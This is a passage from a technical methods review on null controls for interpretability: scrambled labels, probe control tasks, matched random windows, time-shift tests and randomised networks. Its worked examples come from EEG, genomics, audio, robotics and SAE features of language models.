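| All three groups | REVE | among people | 0.805 | 0.490 ± 0.068 | 0.0099 |

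A p-value of 0.0099 is 1/101, which means that none of the 100 scrambled scores reached the real one. For BIOT on the two kinds of dementia, one scrambled score did. For REVE on the same comparison, nine did, so the result is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

All six null means are close to 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.010 for seizures and between 0.068 and 0.114 for diagnoses. The comparison of the two dementias includes only 59 people, no matter how many stretches each person supplies. A score of 0.670 would be about 17 standard deviations above the mean in the seizure null, but could easily occur by chance in the dementia null. A single scrambled run scoring 0.51 would have looked equally reassuring in both.

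The failed comparison is weak evidence that REVE's activations lack the distinction. With 59 people, the test could easily miss a moderate relation. It also used averages per person, while REVE's main score on this comparison, 0.767, came from individual stretches. BIOT passed its null test with 0.687, barely higher than REVE's 0.670, so the two p-values are no reason to think that BIOT has information that REVE lacks.

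The seizure result is much firmer, though its null distribution is probably a little too narrow. Neighbouring stretches of a seizure resemble each other, and shuffling their labels separately ignores that similarity. Researchers with continuous recordings often handle this problem by shifting the labels along in time. But the real score is 29 standard deviations above the null mean, so it would still be clearly above the mean if the null distribution were several times wider.

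Beating the scrambled-label null is only one of the conditions that Zare set for crediting a network. On seizures, REVE beat the strongest conventional method by 5.38 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.36 to 11.22, which includes zero. In distinguishing Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, BIOT scored 0.836 with trained weights and 0.835 with random ones. The classifier depended on the diagnoses in that task, but BIOT's training seems to have added almost nothing. Zare drew up the conditions after the analyses, and none of the study's six tasks met all of them.

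Zare also scrambled labels at an earlier stage, while REVE itself was adapting to a task. The average score on one Korean task was 0.8397 after adaptation with correct labels and 0.8392 with scrambled ones. However, the runs also differed in training length. Those with correct labels could train for up to 20 passes through the data, and those with scrambled labels for only 10. The similar scores therefore don't show that the correct labels were useless, and Zare does not treat the comparison as a test of the labels.

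### Shuffling annotations among features

The examples so far shuffle labels on pieces of data, but researchers can also label the features themselves and shuffle those labels. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, did this with SAE features from Geneformer and scGPT, two networks trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov switched off one feature at a time and recorded which features in later layers changed. He counted each large and consistent change as a connection and found 96,892 connections across four sets of conditions.

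Many of the features had annotations, which are terms such as "DNA damage response" from biological databases. If the connections reflect biology, connected features should often share a term. In the four sets, they did in between 50.9% and 68.5% of the connections where both features had annotations. Kendiukhov then shuffled the annotations among the features of each layer 500 times, keeping each feature's list of terms together. The average share fell to between 8.5% and 23.4%, and p was below 0.002 in every set.

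This null differs from the one in the EEG study. The real connections stay in place, and the cells and their labels are not used. The comparison tests whether connected features share more terms than they would if the lists of terms were assigned at random within each layer.

Connected features shared annotation terms more often than they did under shuffled labels, but the size of the gap was misleading because Kendiukhov had picked the starting features partly for how many annotations they had. In the largest set, 52.4% of connections shared a term, against 8.5% under shuffling. When 20 starting features were picked at random from those that met a minimum standard of annotation, the share was 21.5% in one draw and 26.3% in another. These shares are still 2.5 to 3.1 times the shuffled figure, but only about 40% to 50% of the original one.

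The shuffle probably did not reveal this because a feature with a long list of terms has a term in common with almost any other feature. In the real run, all the starting features had long lists. After shuffling, they had lists of ordinary length, so the share would have dropped even if the connections had nothing to do with biology.

The selection used the labels but did not run again after each shuffle. Rerunning it would mean tracing new connections every time, and one full trace of the largest set took 7.5 hours, so 500 would take about five months. Shuffling only among features with lists of similar length would be a faster remedy. Kendiukhov instead reports the selected and random figures side by side and recommends that others do the same.

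### Random labels for words

An older control from language research also uses random labels, but it measures how well a probe can memorise. Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a network's activations to find out whether some property, such as a word's part of speech, can be read from them. A powerful probe might succeed by memorising which words are nouns, and its accuracy would then reflect its own capacity more than anything the network represents.

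Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, proposed control tasks to measure this. The researcher gives each distinct word a random tag and keeps it for every occurrence. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the word "walk" to illustrate the worry: a probe could learn that this word goes with the tag "verb" without any knowledge of its role in a sentence. In the control task "walk" might be tagged as a preposition everywhere. No grammar could predict that, so the probe has to memorise it. The measure is then

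selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on the language model ELMo were not selective. In predicting parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks but more selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second but substantially less selective, so it was unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

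Permuting labels among examples would give "walk" different tags in different sentences, leaving the probe nothing to memorise, so held-out accuracy should fall to the guessing level. A control task does contain a pattern, so a high score measures how well the probe can learn it and isn't a false alarm. The two designs are easy to confuse because *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, describes control tasks simply as assigning random labels to inputs. The review also takes high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property, which is a stronger conclusion than the subtraction supports.

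Pimentel and colleagues point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the control task doesn't resemble language. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best possible strategy on the control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unseen words. The real and control tasks therefore differ in more than whether the tags mean anything.

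The other problem is that the network may help with the control task, which assumes that only the probe itself can learn random tags. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that reads out properties by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This small gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had pointed to the opposite. The paper concluded that the assumption was at fault. Activations usually make it easy to tell which word is present, which is most of what the control task requires.

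Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, rather than by accuracy. A probe that has to memorise the labels needs more bits, which worsens its score.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used both designs. The study copied activation vectors from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into other runs and trained probes to predict which copies would lead to success. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a vector's original position. One control gave every vector from the same position the same random label, to measure how well a probe can read position. The other shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position,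 so that each position kept its success rate. For all 50 probes, AUROC was higher with the real labels than with the within-position shuffle, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, a difference that position alone can't explain.

### A control that scored 54%

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) applied a control task to SAE features. They ran a collection of English text through the language model LLaMA-3-8B, recorded the SAE's activations for each word, and trained a probe to assign one of 17 parts of speech. The probe's accuracy was 0.88. When they gave each distinct word a random part of speech, the probe still reached 0.54.

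A score of 0.54 is what one should expect from this kind of control, even though guessing evenly among 17 tags would give about 0.06. Words like "the" and "of" make up a large share of any English text, and if some SAE units respond to "the", the probe can learn whatever tag "the" has received. A high control score shows that the activations identify individual words and that the probe can use this information.

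The selectivity is 0.88 − 0.54 = 0.34, so real parts of speech are much easier to read from the SAE than arbitrary tags with the same word-by-word consistency. This doesn't mean that 54 of the 88 points come from memorising and 34 from grammar, because the probe may solve the real task in a different way, for example by using units that respond to many nouns at once, which don't help with random tags.

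Bondielli and colleagues conclude that the identity of the word plays a minor role, but another of their results makes that doubtful. They trained the same kind of probe on the model's embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token before taking any context into account. That probe also had an accuracy of 0.88. A probe with no information about the rest of the sentence thus did as well as the one trained on SAE activations from near the end of the model.

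Both results make sense if the embeddings of nouns already resemble one another. The probe then doesn't have to memorise nouns one by one, which would explain the large margin over random tags, but it can still get nearly all its accuracy from the word alone. The control rules out rote learning of arbitrary pairs, but it doesn't show whether the SAE features respond to a word's role in the sentence or to the word itself. The researchers acknowledge this for small classes such as determiners, where they say a few word-specific units could cover the whole class.

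### Scrambling the input is a different test

Some studies leave the labels alone and scramble the order within each input. For a pipeline that looks for birdsong features, this could mean cutting each call into short pieces and rearranging them. A feature that responds to pitch could have a real relation to the species label and be just as strong on the rearranged call. If it still qualifies, this shows that it doesn't depend on the order of the notes, not that it is a false positive.

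*Beyond Mean Frametime* (Thäns and Latoschik, 2026) tests whether the time virtual-reality systems take to produce each frame, summarized by 24 measures, differs between headsets. In 6,740 recordings of the same song in the same game, the headsets separated clearly, with a Pillai's trace (a standard measure of group separation) of 0.671. Permuting the headset labels 7,000 times gave p < 0.001, so the timings are related to the headset.

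They then restored the labels and shuffled the frame times within each recording, which kept every value but lost the order. When they recomputed the 24 measures, the separation had fallen to 0.375 but was still statistically significant, and the number of headset pairs that differed significantly had fallen from 41 to 29 out of 45. Part of the difference between headsets therefore lies in the order of the frame times, and part in their values.

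Kaushik and Re (2026), in *Computational mapping of resistance-relevant signals in proteins*, also scrambled both labels and inputs, to test classifiers that predict whether a bacterial protein helps to resist antibiotics. With permuted labels, the AUROC was 0.492, close to the chance level of 0.5. With the real labels, it was about 0.94 for intact proteins and between 0.57 and 0.65 when at least 10% of each test protein's positions were scrambled. The scrambled proteins kept their length and their count of each amino acid, so there was no reason to expect the AUROC to fall all the way to 0.5.

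The drop shows that the classifiers depend on order. Kaushik and Re take it as confirmation that the classifiers had learned relevant biology, but they may also have failed because scrambled proteins are unlike anything they were trained on. One classifier labelled over 99% of the resistance proteins correctly after scrambling, but only because it gave nearly every protein that label. Thäns and Latoschik refitted their comparison to the shuffled data, so their 0.375 measures how well the values perform without the order. To get an equivalent figure for proteins, Kaushik and Re would have had to train new classifiers on scrambled ones.

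## Matched random windows

To scramble labels, a researcher needs separate examples to swap them between. In many datasets, the labels mark stretches of something continuous, such as two seconds of a recording, a few hundred letters of a genome or a sentence in a long text. The material between these stretches is unlabeled, so the researcher has to decide what to compare them with.

A matched random window is a stretch chosen at random but resembling a labelled stretch in length, source and other stated properties. Scrambling labels breaks misleading relations along with real ones, whereas matching keeps selected misleading relations in both the labelled and random windows, so they cannot explain a difference between the two. For example, a feature that responds to animal calls should be stronger during calls than during equally loud moments of the same recording.

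### Drawing the windows

The researcher first lists the nuisance properties, before looking at any feature. These are properties that may differ between labelled and unlabelled stretches without being what the label means, such as loudness in audio, base composition in DNA, or word frequency and position in a text. The control then has six steps:

1. For each labelled window, find every stretch of the same length in the same source that does not overlap a labelled one.
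2. Keep the stretches that match the labelled window on each nuisance property, within a fixed tolerance, and draw k of them at random (five, say).
3. Compare the labelled and random sets on every nuisance property to check that the matching worked, and count the labelled windows that have no match.
4. Measure the feature's average activation in each window and compute the difference D, defined below.
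5. For each labelled window, draw one more matched window to stand in for it, and compute D again. Only chance now separates the two sets.
6. Repeat step 5 many times with fresh draws to get a null distribution, and find the p-value of the real D as with scrambled labels.

The difference is

D = (1/n) Σᵢ [ a(wᵢ) − (1/k) Σⱼ a(rᵢⱼ) ]

where wᵢ is the i-th of n labelled windows, rᵢⱼ is its j-th random match, and a is the feature's average activation in a window. As with scrambled labels, any search that used the real labels has to run again for each set of stand-ins.

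The subtraction happens within each source for the same reason that Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *When, Not How Much*, ranked time points within each stretch separately. They were testing forecasts of sparse events, such as sales of an item that nobody buys on most days, and a ranking pooled over all stretches can reward a model for telling busy stretches from quiet ones.

An exclusion rule like the one in step 1 can produce a result by itself. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Loading history and window geometry bound compact-state slip ranking*, trained a small network to recognise when simulated grains under pressure were about to slip. Under their original rule, positive windows, which came shortly before a slip, could enter the data 9 frames after the previous slip, but other windows could enter only after 25. All 231 windows between those two limits were therefore positive. A score that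 used only the time since the last slip reached an average precision of 0.434, compared with about 0.2 for random ordering. Its average precision fell to 0.194 once Zhou and Yu applied the same limit to both kinds of window.

Something similar would happen in the audio example if the researcher kept random windows at least a minute away from any call. Calls come in bouts, so most labelled windows would have other calls nearby and no random window would. A feature that responds to the still air of early morning could then look like a call feature.

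### A feature that tracks loudness

Suppose one of the 4,096 candidate features measures only loudness. Its activation rises by 0.1 for every decibel above the quietest moment of the recording, with some random variation. The 200 labelled calls from the earlier example average 12 decibels above that level, so the feature averages 1.2 during calls.

Random windows from the same recordings average only 5 decibels, which gives an activation of 0.5 and a D of 0.7. Between two sets of random windows, D has a standard deviation of about 0.045. With unmatched windows, the loudness feature's D is therefore more than 15 times this standard deviation.

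The researcher now accepts a random window only if it is within one decibel of the call it is matched to. These windows contain gusts of wind, passing cars and snapping branches, and average 11.9 decibels. The feature averages 1.19 on them, so D is 0.01. That is less than the standard deviation between matched random sets, about 0.02, so the advantage has disappeared. A feature that responds to the calls themselves might average 1.5 during calls and 0.2 in the equally loud windows, and would still have a D of 1.3.

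Features like the first one are a realistic worry. In *Beyond task performance*, Nolasco, Cauzinille and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 88 standard acoustic measurements from the activations of networks used on animal sounds. Loudness was the easiest to predict, with an R² (the share of variation the prediction accounts for) of 0.76, and pitch was the hardest, at 0.33.

### Matching too little

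A nuisance property that the researcher leaves out, or matches too loosely, can be mistaken for the concept. Suppose the researcher had sorted windows into bands five decibels wide instead of using a one-decibel tolerance. Quiet moments are more common than loud ones, so most matches would come from the lower part of each band. If the matched windows averaged 10.5 decibels, the loudness feature would have a D of 0.15, still several standard deviations above zero. With 200 windows, even a small leftover imbalance can produce a result this far from zero, so the researcher checks the match in step 3.

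In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) measured how much an unmatched control can affect a comparison. They compared edits to a signal, but the same problem arises with windows. They trained SAEs on the activations of three networks that received EEG recordings, then removed the alpha band (8 to 12 Hz) from the input. As a control, they removed an equally wide band at 30 to 34 Hz.

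Removing alpha had 7.33 times as large an effect as the control on how often the SAE units were active, averaged over 27 combinations of network, dataset and layer. This alone is not strong evidence that the units are sensitive to alpha, because EEG has more power at low frequencies and removing alpha also changed the signal itself 3.4 to 8.3 times as much as the control did, depending on the dataset. When Cao and colleagues weakened the larger edit in each trial until both edits distorted the signal equally, the average ratio fell to 1.42, with 19 of the 27 combinations above 1.

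The remaining effect depended on the network. The ratio averaged 1.81 for REVE, one of the two EEG networks, and 1.02 for a network trained on ordinary images, which received the EEG as pictures. The result also depends on what counts as an equal removal. When Cao and colleagues divided the original responses by the amount of spectral energy removed, the ratio was 0.28, and below 1 in every combination. They do not offer this as another estimate of the matched effect, because rescaling a result afterwards differs from running a matched experiment. Still, alpha looks special by one measure of size and less than ordinary by another, so a study that reports only one leaves out important information.

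### Matching too much

Matching windows too closely can also remove the difference being tested. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) scored SAE features from a DNA model against predicted binding sites on chromosome 14 for proteins that recognise short patterns of DNA letters. Random windows with the same share of the letters G and C would make a sensible comparison. But windows with the same count of every ten-letter sequence would contain the binding patterns too, so even a perfect binding-site feature would show no advantage.

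When deciding whether to match a property, it helps to ask whether a stretch could have it and still lack the concept. A gust of wind can be as loud as a call, so loudness can be matched when the concept is a call. For a feature that detects shouting, loudness is part of the concept, and a comparison with equally loud, equally high-pitched speech might leave no difference to find. Many cases fall in between. Reporting D with and without each match shows which property accounts for a change and lets readers who disagree about the concept judge for themselves.

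Strict matching can also leave some labelled windows without a match. If the loudest calls are louder than anything else in their recordings, the researcher must either drop them or accept a poor match. Dropping them changes the question the study answers. When Zhou and Yu tightened their rule for choosing windows, they kept 69 of 88 slips, and the typical gap before a slip rose from 48 frames to 78. Their corrected result therefore applies mainly to slips that followed a long quiet period.

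### Calls that nobody labelled

The six steps assume that unlabelled stretches contain no calls. Listeners miss faint calls, and many projects label only a sample. If a share u of the random windows contain unlabelled calls that resemble the labelled ones, the expected difference shrinks to

observed D = (1 − u) × true D

In the example, the genuine call feature had a true D of 1.3. If 30% of the loudness-matched windows contain calls, the observed D is 0.91. The feature then fails a qualifying rule that requires a D of at least 1, and the pipeline may report a zero result even though the feature works as the researcher hoped.

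Matching can make this worse because loud moments in a forest at dawn are more likely to contain a call than quiet ones. For example, u may be 5% among unmatched windows and 30% among windows matched for loudness. If the feature loses its advantage after matching, it may have been tracking loudness, or many of the comparison windows may have contained calls.

The researcher can tell these apart by having someone listen to a random sample of the comparison windows without knowing which set they came from. If 30 of 100 contain calls, dividing 0.91 by 0.7 recovers the 1.3, provided the unlabelled calls activate the feature as strongly as the labelled ones. Faint calls probably activate it less, which would make the correction too large. Drawing the windows from a few completely labelled recordings is safer.

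### Random regions in genomics

Geneticists often test whether two sets of DNA regions lie near each other more often than chance would predict, and they have well-developed methods for drawing random regions for comparison. The simplest method matches only the lengths of the real regions. *Genome-wide enhancer annotations differ significantly in genomic distribution, evolution, and function* compared different lists of enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that increase gene activity, and drew 1,000 random sets of regions with the same lengths as the real ones. It excluded gaps in the assembled genome and regions on a standard blacklist for unreliable measurements, because no enhancer could have been found there.

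*Dnmt3a knockout in excitatory neurons impairs postnatal synapse maturation* used 5,000 random placements. The researchers also moved the real regions along the genome in steps of 50 letters and recomputed the overlap each time. If the overlap falls after a small move, it depends on the exact position, whereas an overlap that stays high over thousands of letters suggests that the regions merely lie in the same part of the genome.

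Other studies match on more than length. *Satellite DNA fragility accompanies complex genome rearrangements and ecDNA oncogene amplification*, a study of bone cancer in dogs, divided the genome by three levels of GC content, three levels of mappability (how reliably a short piece of DNA can be traced to one place) and four levels of copy number. This gave up to 36 combinations, and the shuffling stayed within them.

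The number of combinations grows quickly with each added property, and many soon contain no regions. *matchRanges* (Davis, Mu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a propensity score, which is the estimated probability, given all the nuisance properties, that a region belongs to the set of interest rather than the background pool. The software then picks background regions whose scores are distributed like those of the set of interest. It can pick the background region with the nearest score for each region of interest, sample at random and reject candidates to match the distribution, or sample within bands of the score.

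Two regions can have the same score for different reasons, one because of its GC content and another because it lies near many genes. Matching on the score therefore balances the sets as a whole, but not necessarily each pair. Davis and colleagues advise users to plot every property in both sets after matching, and to make sure the pool contains every kind of region found in the real set.

All these methods place regions one at a time, but real regions tend to clump. In *bootRanges*, Mu, Davis and colleagues (2023) tested whether DNA variants linked to cholesterol lie close to stretches of DNA that are accessible in liver cells. The result was 18.5 standard deviations above chance when they shuffled regions individually, but about 4 when they resampled whole blocks of the genome, which kept neighbouring variants together. In a simulation with no real association, shuffling gave roughly the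 right average but far too narrow a spread, which led to too many false positives. Resampling blocks gave a false-positive rate close to the intended level.

The same thing happens with calls. Suppose the 200 calls come in 20 bouts of 10, and a feature unrelated to calls has a correlation of 0.5 between windows in the same bout. The variance of its average over the calls is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times what it would be for 200 scattered windows. The standard deviation is about 2.3 times as large, so a difference of 4 standard deviations measured against scattered windows is only about 1.7 when the bouts are taken into account.

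### Why slow drift looks like a relation

In 2021 the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency. The report was satire with a serious purpose, as The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* explains. Firing rates and prices both change slowly, and two slowly changing series often correlate by chance.

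The article gives the example of an experiment that runs under one condition for about 100 trials and then switches to another. A neuron drops out of the recording at about the same time because the electrode has moved. The recording therefore shows the neuron as active in the first condition and silent in the second, and a test that counts every trial as a separate observation reports a very strong relation between condition and activity. But the switch and the drop-out coincided only once.

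Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated this on a larger scale. He generated ten neurons over 200 trials, each with about two slow changes in firing rate at random times, and separately generated a condition that switched every 50 to 70 trials. He used a regression to predict the condition from the neurons. The standard significance test gave a positive result in all 1,000 simulations, although the neurons and the condition were unrelated.

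Holding out data does not solve this problem. When Harris held out randomly chosen trials, the neurons improved the prediction in 100% of simulations, because each held-out trial had nearly identical neighbours in the training data. When he held out runs of consecutive trials, false positives still occurred in 54% of simulations for the switching condition and 92% for a slowly drifting variable.

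Harris considers a correlation between two series real if it would hold across repeats of the experiment, not just across moments within one session. By that standard, if a feature declines from dawn to mid-morning in a single recording while the birds fall silent, the recording is close to one observation, no matter how many calls it contains.

### Shifting the whole label track

A circular shift deals with clumps and drift by moving all the labels together. The researcher slides a recording's label track along by, say, 90 seconds, and moves the labels that fall off the end to the beginning. Except at the join, the calls keep their lengths and the gaps between them, and only their alignment with the sound changes. Scoring the feature at many shifts gives a null distribution in which the shifted calls are as clumped as the real ones. If there are several recordings, each gets its own random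 shift.

*A Probabilistic Framework for Decoding Behavior From in vivo Calcium Imaging Data* recommends this control for recordings of neurons because shuffling every data point separately often produces signals that no neuron could generate, which makes the real result look more significant than it is.

Small shifts need care because they leave most of the alignment intact. *Tablet-Camera Iris Landmarks and EEG/PPG-Derived Arousal Indices During Naturalistic Reading* used 30-second windows that advanced in steps of 5 seconds, so neighbouring windows shared 25 seconds of data. The researchers excluded shifts shorter than a minute, twice the window length. For calls, the minimum shift should be at least the length of a bout.

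Zhou and Yu tested their slip predictor by circularly shifting its scores separately within each of 18 simulations, repeating this 100,000 times. The unshifted scores had an average precision of 0.310, while the central 95% of shifted results extended up to 0.257. Random ordering would average 0.173, so comparing 0.310 only with that figure would have overstated the evidence. The predictor's scores were related to the slips, but the time since the last slip, measured using only past data, was a better predictor, with an average precision of 0.534 on the same windows.

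The circular shift fails when the two ends of a recording differ, because joining them creates a jump that the original didn't have. In Harris's simulations, the jump made shifted data worse at predicting, so the real alignment looked better than it should have, and false positives were much more common than with a shift that does not wrap around. Bunched labels can also produce false positives. If a feature drifts steadily upward through a recording and the calls all come near the end, the real alignment puts them at the top of the drift, and almost any shift moves them to a lower part. The real alignment then scores higher than nearly all the shifts, even if the feature is unrelated to the calls.

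Harris's alternative is the linear shift, which *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) sets out in general form. It slides the middle part of one series along the other by up to N steps each way, without wrapping. For a test at level α, the true alignment must rank in the top α(N + 1). With 19 steps each way and a level of 0.05, it must rank above all 38 others. In the simulations, this gave false positives 2.7% of the time for the switching condition and 2.9% for the drifting variable, and detected real relations 100% and 89% of the time. The method discards data at the ends, and its guarantee holds only if one of the series is stationary, meaning it has no consistent trend from the start of a session to the end.

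Dawn recordings break that condition if birds and background noise both decline every morning. With at least five recordings made under the same conditions, the researcher can instead pair the activations from one recording with the labels from another. Five recordings can be matched with their five label tracks in 120 ways. Swapped labels still line up with the time of morning, so a feature that only declines after sunrise does about as well with the wrong labels as with the right ones. Harris warns that this method can still mislead if something varies between recordings, such as an equipment fault that worsens over the same weeks in which the animals change their behaviour.

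These shifts control for rhythm and drift but not for loudness. Moving the labels away from the calls also moves them away from the loud moments, so a loudness feature scores much higher on the real labels than on any shifted ones. Matched windows control for whichever properties the researcher lists, which can include loudness.

### SAE features around a robot's movements

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, used windows around events to find features in two robot-control models, OpenVLA and π0.5. They took the turning points in the path of the robot's gripper, about four to seven per attempt, and grouped them into recurring events such as grasping or releasing an object. They chose these moments without using the SAE.

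They then scored each SAE feature in a window around every event by subtracting the feature's average over the window and measuring how closely the result resembled a spike, a step up or a step down at the event. For comparison, they ranked features by average activation in the same windows and over the whole task. To test the rankings, they switched off the top features one at a time and let the robot attempt its tasks in simulation.

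| How the features were chosen (OpenVLA, top five) | Success after switching one off | Change from 68.0% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spike or step at events | 48.8% | −19.2 |
| High average near events | 63.8% | −4.2 |
| High average over the whole task | 63.5% | −4.5 |
| Random active features | 68.7% | +0.7 |

The two rankings by average activation shared 95% of their top features, so the features most active near events were nearly always the most active in general. A researcher who looked only at the event windows would have seen strong activity and might have given these features names like "grasping". Comparing event windows with random windows from the same attempts cancels out constant activity, and subtracting the window's average has a similar effect.

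This study used random features as its baseline, which shows that the chosen features affect the robot more than others do. It doesn't show how well the best of several thousand features would match a spike or a step around moments when nothing in particular happened. Scoring the features again around random moments from the same attempts would measure this. The need for this control is clearer in the part of π0.5 that generates movements, where switching off a top feature from any of the three rankings cut success by 81 to 96 points. The damage therefore gives no reason to think that the features picked by spikes and steps are specific to events.

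The choice of baseline can also change which of two datasets looks more structured. In *Structure Across Voices*, Sinha and Chavan (2026) used audio networks to compare the order of sounds in recordings of sperm whales, people, finches and marmosets. They used 1,952 sounds from each species, in 252 blocks of at most 16. Finches had the strongest repeated patterns against an ordinary shuffle within blocks. Against a stricter shuffle that kept each sound's recording source and rough position in the block, one sound predicted the next about equally well in finches and whales. They caution against subtracting one result from the other because they also grouped the sounds differently for the stricter test.

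### Using scrambled labels and matched windows together

No published study seems to have run both scrambled labels and matched random windows on the same SAE features. The closest is a study of mouse brains, *Temporal progression along discrete coding states during decision-making* (Lang, La Camera and Fontanini, 2023). The researchers recorded neurons while mice tasted a liquid and then licked left or right depending on which liquid it was. They used a statistical model to divide the activity into recurring states, then looked for states that were more common in some types of trial than in others. They found 4 that distinguished sweet from bitter and 15 that distinguished left from right.

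When they scrambled the trial labels, these counts fell to an average of 0.3 and to zero. They also kept the labels and disturbed the timing, either by circularly shifting each neuron's activity or by swapping moments of joint activity. This reduced the number of states only modestly, but it removed the order found in the real data, where the states for taste came first, then those for the correct side, then those for the action.

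The two controls gave different results because they remove different information. Disturbing the timing left each neuron's firing rate intact, and the rates alone may be enough to tell trial types apart. Lang and colleagues might have concluded that their method finds states in any data if they had run only the timing control. Scrambling the labels alone could not have shown them that the timing carried separate information.

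For a feature-finding pipeline, the pairing is a design assembled from established parts. The researcher runs the same pipeline with the same qualifying rule against each control and compares which features survive. In the audio example, four kinds of feature should give different patterns:

| What the feature tracks | Labels scrambled across all recordings | Windows from the same recording, matched on loudness | Label track shifted within each recording |
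|---|---|---|---|
| Animal calls | beats it | beats it | beats it |
| Loudness | beats it | does not | beats it |
| Hiss in the recordings with most calls | beats it | does not | does not |
| Slow drift that happens to line up with bouts | beats it | often beats it | usually does not |

All four features beat the scrambled labels because each has some relation to the real labels. The other two columns separate the features, but only for the nuisances those controls were built to catch. If leaves rustle whenever an animal moves and calls, a feature for rustling could pass all three controls. To build a control for rustling, the researcher would first have to notice it, for instance by listening to moments when the feature is strong but nobody has marked a call.

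## Randomising the network, the activations or the dictionary

Scrambled labels and matched windows test whether a feature is related to a label, but not where the relation comes from. Suppose a feature in the audio example passes all of those controls and responds to animal calls. This would not show that the network learned to represent calls during training. Calls and wind sound different, so a network with random weights would also produce different activations for them, and an SAE might find a call feature there too.

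A researcher can test whether a feature depends on the network, the activations or the dictionary by randomising one of them and leaving the labels unchanged. A feature that also appears in this control may still track calls well, but it isn't evidence that the randomised part was needed to produce it.

The best-known early example is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier supposedly relied on. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and drew the maps again. Some popular methods gave nearly the same map as before, with the object still clearly outlined, so their maps couldn't show what the network had learned.

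### What each control removes

In an SAE, a researcher can randomise the encoder weights, which determine when each unit is active, or the decoder directions, which the active units add to the rebuilt vector.

| Control | What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | Claim in doubt if the control does as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | The network's weights | Architecture, inputs and SAE training | Training the network produced these features |
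| Shuffled activations | How coordinates combine within a vector | The values in each coordinate | The features depend on patterns across coordinates |
| Frozen encoder | What activates each unit | The decoder and thresholds still train | The SAE had to learn when units should be active |
| Frozen decoder | Each unit's direction | The encoder still trains | The SAE had to learn the directions |
| Permuted decoder | Which direction belongs to which unit | All activations and the set of directions | The score depends on a unit's direction |
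| Sparsity-matched random encoder | What activates each unit, with no training afterwards | The average number of active units | The score depends on anything the SAE learned |
| Random directions | The direction that an intervention removes | The size and place of the change | The effect is specific to this feature |

A control can cast doubt only on the claim in its own row. For example, if a random network gives equally good features, that is not evidence that SAE training was unnecessary, because an SAE was trained on the random network too.

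### Random network weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version they redrew every weight from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the matrix it belonged to. In another they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. They also used the models' initial weights, which Pythia's developers had saved before training.

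They also needed a control that should fail, so they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise at each occurrence. The word "stop", for example, never entered the model as the same vector twice.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE, named them with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and scored the names with the fuzzing test. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed near chance. The SAEs also rebuilt the activations of the randomised models about as well as those of the trained one. A smaller set of runs with ten times as much SAE training gave similar results.

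Randomised versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored noticeably lower than the trained version, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits a 2023 result from Bricken and colleagues, who found that naming scores separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones.

How the weights were randomised also mattered. Models with their original starting weights resembled the trained models less than models with redrawn weights did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the typical size of the weights, and their redrawing procedure keeps the trained size. A study that used only the starting weights might have found a larger gap between trained and random models and credited all of it to learning.

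They had expected the trained and random models to have different kinds of features, so they also measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If p(t) is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, counted over its strongest examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

with logarithms to base 2. A feature that responds only to "stop" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers contain more abstract features. In the randomised models it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

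Entropy can't replace the naming score, because the noise control had high entropy in every layer. A feature that responds to unrelated tokens looks very abstract by this measure. Unlike the controls, the trained models had features that both had high entropy and could be named.

### Random networks keep the structure of their inputs

One reply to this result is that the SAEs on random networks correctly recovered structure that was already in the text. Most words are absent from most passages, and each word carries meaning. A random network can pass this structure on to its activations.

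Heap and colleagues show how this works for a single multiplication by a random matrix. Suppose the input x is a sparse mixture of features,

x = Dz + noise

where z is a list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the strengths z the same. If z contains an entry for "stop", an SAE may be able to find that entry in the output, whether or not W is trained.

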